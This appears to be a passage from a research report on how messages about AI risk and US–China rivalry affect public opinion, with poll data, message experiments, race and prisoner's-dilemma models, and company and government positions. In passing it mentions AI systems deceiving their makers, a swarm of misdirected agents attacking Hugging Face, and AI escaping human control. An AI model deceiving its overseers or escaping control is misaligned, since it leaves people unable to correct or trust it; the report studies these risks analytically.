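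Other events in those weeks could also have affected opinion. The Politico poll began on September 13, just as warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. President Trump was arguing against a slowdown, saying it would help China, and the midterm elections were approaching. Even a perfect series of monthly polls could not easily separate the effect of the hacks from the effect of what prominent people said about them.

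The best remedy would be to ask the same people the old questions again. Pew Research Center could ask its panel the June question about American leadership, and a fall from 43% would at least show that something had changed. Repeating the AI Policy Institute's question on loss of control would be less informative, because 84% of voters already agreed before the break-ins, so the figure had little room to rise however frightened people became.

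## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Polls show that most Americans put human control of AI ahead of competing with China. Experiments, unlike these polls, can test whether hearing about the danger of losing control of AI or falling behind China changes people's minds. Researchers have run several experiments with messages about AI, but few of the messages mentioned a rival.

### The 2018 arms-race experiment

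The best-known exception was part of the 2018 survey. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had all 2,000 respondents read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. A quarter of them read nothing more. The others read one of three continuations:

- **Stay ahead of China.** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI so that the country would keep its lead. In a leaked memo, a US security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
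- **The race risks war.** The two countries might rush to deploy military systems that they could not fully understand or control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warned that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** This text opened with the same paragraph about a dangerous race but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and said that researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

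Respondents then rated two policy statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows averages calculated from the published answers, with "don't know" counted as the overall average, as in the original analysis.

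| Message | Agree with investing more | Average score, investing | Agree with cooperating | Average score, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text only | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| The race risks war | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the message about war had a statistically significant effect, and only on investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement with investing by 27%. They give no unit for that figure, either in the full report or in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the web version of the chapter. A reader could easily think that support fell by 27 percentage points, or that 27% of supporters changed their minds. The figure matches the fall in the average score:

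(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 27%

Expressing the change as a percentage makes it look large because zero is the middle of the scale. If the average had started at 0.2, the same fall would have been 84%. The message lowered the average by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, a d of roughly 0.15. The share who agreed with investing fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

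Even this small effect could be due to chance. Three messages and two statements give six comparisons, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 26% if the comparisons are independent. Zhang and Dafoe's preregistration of their analysis doesn't remove this problem. The common-humanity text also included the whole paragraph about a race out of control, yet support for investing hardly changed. Musk's talk of world war may have frightened people more than Hawking's warning did, or the difference may be due to chance.

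The call to stay ahead of China did not make people keener to invest. They were slightly less keen than the comparison group, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The comparison group had also read about a race with China, so the experiment tested whether an argument for winning adds anything to news of the race. It can't show the effect of that news by itself, so it doesn't rule out the idea that rivals move people. It also doesn't establish that warning of war works better than calling for victory, since those two groups' average scores on investing differed by only about 0.09 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.23.

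People's support for spending more on military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05. Those who had read about the risk of war treated the policies slightly more as alternatives, but the correlation was still weak (−0.12). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicators need to explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. Otherwise, a campaign could increase support for cooperation without reducing support for an arms build-up.

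### Headlines about catastrophe

Some researchers worry that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, about one in seven British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophe, present harms or the benefits of AI. A comparison group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

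The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are larger than the effect of the war message in 2018, but changing what people think a technology could do, just after they have read about it, is easier than changing their views on military spending.

The results for present harms were mixed:

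- In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. A distraction would have lowered them.
- In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed statistical significance.
- In the third and largest, the same comparison gave a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within chance.

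The second result is the best evidence for distraction. It deserves some weight even though it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a larger experiment did not reproduce it, which is a good reason to doubt it. In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. Similarly, researchers found during the pandemic that worry about the virus did not replace worry about the climate.

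These experiments measured answers within minutes of reading, so they can't show what months of news coverage would do. They also can't rule out distraction in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift towards speculative dangers even if the public's concerns do not. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how to divide them between risks such as biased software and extinction, even if a person can worry about both.

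People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment reacted to a danger that had no foreign state behind it, which matters for the popular claim. The experiment did not test a message about a rival, so it remains unknown whether people would have reacted more if the headlines had named a foreign state.

### Short texts, long texts and familiar harms

A single sentence about AI's dangers barely changes support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a sentence about how AI could improve lives and others a sentence about how it could disrupt them and even end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the fearful one, and 58% among those who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films.

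Longer texts may have a larger effect. In May 2024, researchers gave a national sample of 3,165 Americans either a bare definition of AI or a mock news article of just over 400 words about its benefits or its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects, such as jobs, health care and policing. On education, the benefits article described personal tuition, while the risks article said pupils might never learn to write. The articles strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. But because each article covered so many subjects, the experiment can't show which harm or benefit changed people's views.

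Even a message about one narrow subject can change which AI policies people support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of their 2,142 American participants about ways AI could help the environment. Those participants became more optimistic about AI's environmental effects and more willing to subsidise AI, but less supportive of regulating it. Messages about what a country would gain by leading in AI may also weaken support for rules, simply because they are partly about AI's benefits.

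The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that campaigners don't need to invoke a foreign enemy. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about AI's risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers offer three explanations for this: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't relate an AI takeover to anything they have experienced.

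If messages about AI risk failed mainly because people avoid thinking about death, a message about nuclear war with China should fail too. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with changing opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but the film also depicted war with the Soviet Union, so familiarity and rivalry could both have helped.

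Nearness may matter more for AI than it does for climate change. In a 2023 experiment by Choi, people saw more risk in AI when they read about its effects in the near future than in the distant future, but they did not see more benefit. Perhaps people have less settled ideas about when AI will affect them than about when the climate will change. Still, people who see more risk do not necessarily act on it, and climate messages about nearness failed to produce action.

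### The AI system as the enemy

A communicator could also leave China out and present the AI system itself as the adversary. If people are especially alert to hostile agents, this should alarm them. The Terminator films have already made the idea of a hostile AI familiar, and this approach doesn't give anyone a reason to rush to beat another country.

Researchers have hardly tested whether presenting AI as a rival makes people more concerned about its risks. In Germany, 862 people read an article about AI as a source of scientific information, and they trusted the technology more when the article described it in machine-like terms than in human-like ones. This result is only loosely relevant, because distrusting a chatbot's scientific information is very different from regarding it as an enemy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing AI in human terms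 may make speculative agents easier to imagine, but that nobody has yet established how much this contributes to public fear.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to comparing reactions to a rival with reactions to an abstract risk. Each AI expert read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI systems whose aims differ from people's. Another was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* that predicts very powerful AI within years. Elsewhere, that work argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. The others were an older warning about technology in general by Bill Joy and a neutral news story. But the texts also differ in author, age, style and vividness, so a stronger reaction to one of them would not show that rivalry caused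 it. An experiment on the general public would also need texts that differ only in whether they include an adversary.

The more a message makes the AI system sound like a villain with plans, the less readers may think about the company that built it. A campaigner could avoid this by naming the company as the opponent. The company intends to build the system and profits from it, and the law could make it stop. Naming it might appeal to the same instincts as naming a foreign rival, without giving voters a reason to want their own country to develop AI faster.

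### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that spent about an hour listening to the case that AI could cause human extinction. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he gave a short talk about the book at Harvard, discussed objections with the physics teacher Greg Kestin, and took questions.

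About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards, assuming companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times.

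People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 with little prior familiarity, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The survey of Soares's audience is much weaker evidence than an experiment because it had no comparison group. After an evening with a persuasive speaker, people may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even though the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of those present did not provide matching answers. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

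The result is compatible with the extinction message doing poorly in the message test. An hour of argument gives people time to raise doubts and hear replies, which a short message can't do, and those who volunteer for it may be unusually willing to think about disaster. Random assignment would separate these explanations. Organisers could accept more applications than there are seats, draw lots, and survey both those who got in and those who didn't.

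### Fearing AI and wanting it for the army

In a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite. The survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covered six uses, ranging from systems that advise officers to weapons that kill without a human decision. The result casts doubt on campaigners' usual assumption that people who see more danger in AI will want less of it.

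Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents reason from strategic necessity. If AI is dangerous, they may want their own army to have it before somebody else does. This would be a serious problem for campaigners, because a frightening message could then increase support for the technology it warns against.

But the survey doesn't show that frightening people has this effect, because the researchers didn't try to frighten anyone. People who think AI is extremely powerful may rate it as both dangerous and useful in war, and some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Seeing benefits in AI was the strongest predictor of support for its military use, and a general willingness to use military force also predicted support. In every country, people were least willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force.

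*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. This is also a correlation, and the two findings are compatible because someone can want both strict rules for companies and better AI for the army, just as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could want both investment and cooperation. It is unclear which wish would prevail if a country had to give one up.

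### Security messages about climate change

In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, Myers and colleagues (2012) gave 1,127 Americans an article about the risks of climate change to the environment, to public health or to national security, along with the benefits of acting. The health article was the most likely to make people hopeful. The security article seemed to anger people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. They were among those it was meant to persuade, since climate campaigners have long hoped that talking about national security would win over people who don't care about the environment.

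The anger may have come from suspicion. Someone who thinks environmentalists exaggerate may resent hearing the same demands in military terms. A conservative who is told that beating China requires strict AI rules could react the same way, especially if the speaker was calling for those rules before mentioning China. But the researchers measured feelings, which do not always change policy support. Climate change also has no enemy government behind it, so they tested a security message rather than one about a rival.

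In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) replaced the usual reason for cutting emissions, reducing climate risk, with others such as economic benefits, better health and stronger communities. Here too, the new reasons won hardly any more support. The study is evidence that rewording in general does little, but it didn't test messages about competition with another country. Opinions about AI may be easier to change, since Americans had been hearing about climate policy for decades by 2016. However, the effects in 2018 were small even though people had heard far less about AI then than Americans have now.

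### Using a rival to warn about AI

People who would ignore a warning about losing control of AI can be moved by a threat from a rival. Republicans give more priority to competing with China than Democrats do. After Sputnik, supporters of education spending used fear of the Soviet Union to pass a law they already wanted, and supporters of AI safety might do something similar. Competition with China could also justify tighter security at AI companies to stop other states from stealing their models.

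A message can also mention the rival honestly, since a race can make loss of control more likely if each side skips tests to avoid falling behind. Leaving this out would make the danger harder to understand. A communicator could add that an accident in a Chinese laboratory might endanger Americans too, so each country needs to know that the other is being careful. On average, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents saw a 48% chance of cooperation with China on making AI safe and aligned with human values, higher than for any of the four other issues they considered.

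The main argument against messages about a rival is that they suggest an obvious remedy, going faster. People may remember the rival and forget the call for caution. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that merely talking about a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. Zhang and Dafoe cautioned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions. Campaigners also can't control how others use the message. Once people believe a Chinese lead would be a disaster, a company that opposes regulation can use that belief in its advertisements.

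A message that reaches more people can therefore do more harm. Its value to someone who wants caution depends on how many people it engages and which policy they then prefer:

net support for caution = people newly engaged × (share wanting caution − share wanting speed)

A message that engages more people can still produce less net support for caution. As an invented example, suppose a message about a rival engages 100 people, of whom 40 want caution and 60 want speed, while a message about loss of control engages only 40 people, of whom 30 want caution and 10 want speed. Subtracting the people who want speed from those who want caution gives −20 for the first message and +20 for the second. Experiments would have to supply the real numbers, and they would need to measure what people want as well as how many pay attention.

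The existing experiments neither confirm the fear of a backlash nor show that messages about a rival help. In 2018, the call to stay ahead of China neither raised support for military investment nor produced the enthusiasm that advocates of such messages would expect. In a much smaller online experiment, 40 Americans imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Nine in ten conservatives and two in ten liberals authorised the strike. The scenario did not noticeably change support for international cooperation, but with so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

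For now, someone who wants slower or safer development has slightly more reason to describe the race itself as dangerous than to call for winning it. Of these rival messages, only the 2018 message about war had a measured effect toward restraint, and that effect was small and may have been due to chance. A campaigner who wants only better security against foreign theft could reasonably choose differently, because that policy doesn't require anyone to slow down.

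A better experiment would give four groups equally vivid texts. The first would describe a Chinese lead in AI, the second a US–China race that ends in loss of control over AI, the third an AI system that deceives its makers with no foreign country involved, and the fourth something unrelated. Participants would then say how long a delay they would accept for stricter safety tests if China might use the time to catch up. They would also divide a small real payment between a group that works for AI safety and one that promotes American leadership in AI. A month later, they would read an opposing message and answer again.

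With about 700 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two texts as small as the 2018 effect. If the text about a Chinese lead made people more interested in AI but less willing to accept a delay, campaigners for caution should stop using it, even if it reached many people.

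## How governments and AI companies weigh rivalry against long-run risk

Voters can ask for caution in a poll without giving anything up, but presidents and chief executives have to decide how fast to develop AI, and many of them give more weight to rivals than to long-run risk. They may be reacting to rivals as the psychological theories predict. But slowing down alone may also be a bad strategy, and companies that profit from the idea of a race may have persuaded officials that there is one.

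### What the US government chose

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In its opening statement, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a matter of national security. A later line, quoted by Asia Times, compares the contest to the space race. The plan would remove regulations, discourage state AI laws, and speed up data center construction, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists safety work in the plan, including testing AI systems, understanding how they work inside, and preventing biological attacks. But a list of more than 90 actions can't show whether officials would put winning or safety first if they had to choose.

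In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump responded a day later at his golf resort in Ireland, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he calls the fear a hoax and promises that robots will not take over the world.

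Trump said the danger of losing control of AI was not real, not that it worried him less than China did. Anyone who believed the danger was not real would refuse to slow down, whether or not threats from rivals affected them more strongly than other risks. Psychology could still explain the belief, because people sometimes dismiss a danger when acting on it would mean giving up something they want, but his statements can't show whether that happened here.

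Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, is a clearer case of someone weighing both dangers. He agreed that AI needed some safety measures so that it "doesn't run away". But he told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, the United States would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American.

After Trump hosted President Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two sides planned another exchange by November. Days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither step obliges anyone to slow down, so an administration could accept both whether it puts its lead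 over China first or takes the danger seriously but doesn't trust China to keep an agreement.

### What Anthropic chose

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks its models need as they become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

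Few companies put this trade-off in writing. Under the new policy, the same danger can lead to different decisions depending on how close the nearest competitor is. Those competitors include other American companies, so fear of China can't be the whole explanation. The obvious defence is that a company without a lead makes nobody safer by stopping if a less careful company carries on. That is reasonable if the others are less careful, but every company in a race can believe this about the rest.

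Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the whole industry should slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misdirected agents would do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits to pace among companies in democracies, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which didn't require it to slow down.

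The plan accounted for rivals throughout. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed limits on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

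Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with the call within a day, and Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies to go ahead and slow down on their own, and to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic when a damaging cyberattack could expose them to lawsuits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that China's state-run Global Times saw the call as an attempt to hold China back.

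Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to the others. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company trying to lead also pushes its competitors to build faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

### A race without any bias

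Companies and states can cut corners on safety even if they judge every danger correctly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

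Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

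Safety can't go above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
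| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between rivals makes the race safer in every column. Surprisingly, information about capability makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Mutual inspections could therefore add to the danger by revealing how capable each side is. Inspectors might avoid this by reporting on precautions but not on capability.

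Nobody in the model is short-sighted or prejudiced, but the model takes enmity as given, and psychology could affect how strong that enmity is. If in-group bias makes Americans think a Chinese success would be worse than it really would be, it raises enmity (e), and the race becomes more dangerous even if every team calculates perfectly. The model also assumes that teams can't make agreements and that they know how risky their own AI is, which no company knows today.

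### Two states that would both rather stop

In a simpler example without levels of safety, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If only one races, it gains 20 from its lead and the other loses 40. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead. Each state that races also adds a 10% chance that people lose control of AI, in which case both states lose 100. These numbers are invented. In each cell, our result comes first and the rival's second.

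| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0, 0 | −50, 10 |
| We race | 10, −50 | −20, −20 |

We do better by racing whether the rival pauses (10 instead of 0) or races (−20 instead of −50). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with −20, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The answer changes as the disaster gets worse. The next table varies only its severity and shows how we fare if we race and if we pause.

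| Cost of disaster to each state | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Race (10 against 0) | Race (−20 against −50) |
| 300 | Pause (0 against −10) | Race (−60 against −70) |
| 500 | Pause (0 against −30) | Pause (−90 against −100) |

When the disaster is a loss of 300, each state wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, it should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. Its reasoning is that states would race only if they expected superintelligence to give them a decisive military advantage, and that such a powerful technology would also be the most likely to start a war or escape control. But if the prize and the disaster both double, the best replies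 stay the same, so the argument works only if the danger grows faster than the prize.

Verification can make restraint worthwhile even when the disaster costs only 100. Suppose both states promise to pause, and a state that cheats has a chance q of being caught early enough for the other to start racing too. Cheating then brings 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails:

value of cheating = 10 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 10 − 30q

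If the chance q that inspectors catch a violation is above one third, cheating is worse than keeping the promise. Inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and the agreement would still hold.

Even one third may be difficult in practice. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data center training a more powerful AI looks like one answering questions about recipes. Amodei himself thinks a verification system could take years to build, according to Sfrijan (2026) in *Donald Trump respinge apelurile pentru încetinirea dezvoltării AI*.

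Rivals are also rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) accounts for a gap between a leader and a laggard, and for uncertainty about the technology. In one outcome, according to The New Indian Express, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse for it, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, showing Beijing the evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face attack might encourage restraint more than another export control would, and the new incident channel could be useful for sharing it.

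### The case for staying ahead

It can still be reasonable to worry about a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive lead could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy it controls. If AI helps to build better AI, as Amodei says it has begun to, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. Because a country that fell that far behind couldn't recover, even someone who thinks this outcome unlikely could reasonably make large sacrifices to prevent it.

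*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing to build superintelligence, but first gives a numerical case for it. Suppose American leaders see a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't, and consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control of AI. If building it first would prevent that dominance, and they put their own chance of losing control below 20%, building it looks safer.

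A lead can also make the leader more careful, as Amodei argues, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6. If it widened the lead to 0.4 without raising enmity, its safety would rise to 0.8. But if its methods, such as cutting off a rival's chips, also raised enmity to 1, its safety would fall to 0.4. Amodei's plan therefore depends partly on how China reacts, and the Global Times article is discouraging.

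In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he doubts that the United States could count on controlling it.

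It is also uncertain whether China is in the same race. It announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but Transformer reports that its main AI strategy never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In its latest five-year plan, the government says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. The heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than American ones. A government can also change its plans quickly or keep a military project secret. This evidence is a good reason for the United States not to rush, but it does little to justify letting its lead disappear.

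### How companies promoted the race

Transformer describes how companies have used rivalry with China to lobby US policymakers. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, including to justify a request for looser copyright rules.

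Companies have used the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling chips to China so that America wins, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Governments evidently can't choose a policy based on the rivalry alone, which leaves lobbyists plenty of room to influence the choice.

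Still, people who gain from a warning may sincerely believe it, and it may be true. The article's author wrote the research behind it with three others. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long criticized race rhetoric, so his earlier work is not independent support for the article. Transformer also discloses that its main funder backed research groups that helped shape President Biden's China policy.

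Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of the race itself. They acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real competition for researchers and real national ambitions. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that describing AI development as an arms race misrepresented the technology's risks and added new ones. Such talk could create a race by changing what each side expects from the other. In the middle row of the second payoff table, a state convinced that its rival will race should race too, even if the rival had meant to pause.

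There is only anecdotal evidence that this has happened. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai who complained that the Action Plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Historians would need records from inside the Chinese government to find out whether the line affected any decision.

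### Telling bias, strategy and lobbying apart

A speech about beating China fits all three explanations, so better evidence has to come from situations where they predict different behaviour. One such situation would be a serious offer of mutual limits that both sides could verify. A leader who races only because the rival might cheat should accept the offer. A leader who exaggerates the rival's threat might still refuse, and so might one who cares a lot about relative gains, as some participants in experiments did. A company that uses China as an excuse should oppose the limits if they reduce its revenue, even if they hold China back equally.

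Private records would help too. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. This suggests the officials believed what they said in public, although lobbyists may have helped convince them. Researchers could check whether officials began talking about a race before or after meeting company representatives, and whether companies stop mentioning China once it no longer helps them. They would have to allow for politicians using a rival to sell policies they already wanted, as some did after Sputnik.

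Bias is the hardest explanation to detect because nobody agrees on how dangerous rivals or long-run risks are. Running the proposed power-grid experiment with officials would avoid this problem. If officials set aside more money against a rival's sabotage than against an equal AI failure, and did not expect the saboteur to try again, strategy would be a poor explanation for the difference.

So far, the behaviour of the AI companies looks mostly strategic. Their leaders kept building while asking for limits that would bind everyone, as players in a prisoner's dilemma should. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but he changed his mind as the evidence of danger grew. However, companies could also ask for such limits out of commercial interest. Sacks called the request regulatory capture, meaning that established companies want rules that hold back newer ones. One test would be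 whether Anthropic supports limits that would let its competitors catch up.

Strategy explains less about the White House, because the strategic argument assumes that leaders believe in the shared danger and feel trapped by it, and Trump says he doesn't believe in it. Lobbying, ideology or unfamiliarity could explain his position, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes loss of control as less familiar to policymakers than the other dangers of a race.

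### Why policy can differ from majority opinion

Most Americans prefer caution on AI, but few base their vote on it, so a president can disappoint them with little political risk. Companies care much more about each decision. One political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. In statements collected by the American Presidency Project, business leaders praised the Action Plan, one of them for "removing roadblocks".

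The public also wants two things that may conflict. One is American leadership, and RAND concluded in 2025 that the public and the government agreed on it, "at least for now". A president who promises to win is therefore giving people part of what they want. Congress could insist on the other part, but it is divided, and passing a law takes far more than majority support in a poll.

Officials' jobs may matter as much as their psychology. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. These officials presumably have the same instincts about enemies as White House officials, but they aren't responsible for keeping the country ahead of China. The survey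 is now old, and it asked about regulation in general. Asking the same officials whether they would still support stricter rules if those rules let China take the lead would show how much of their support depends on not having to compete with a rival.
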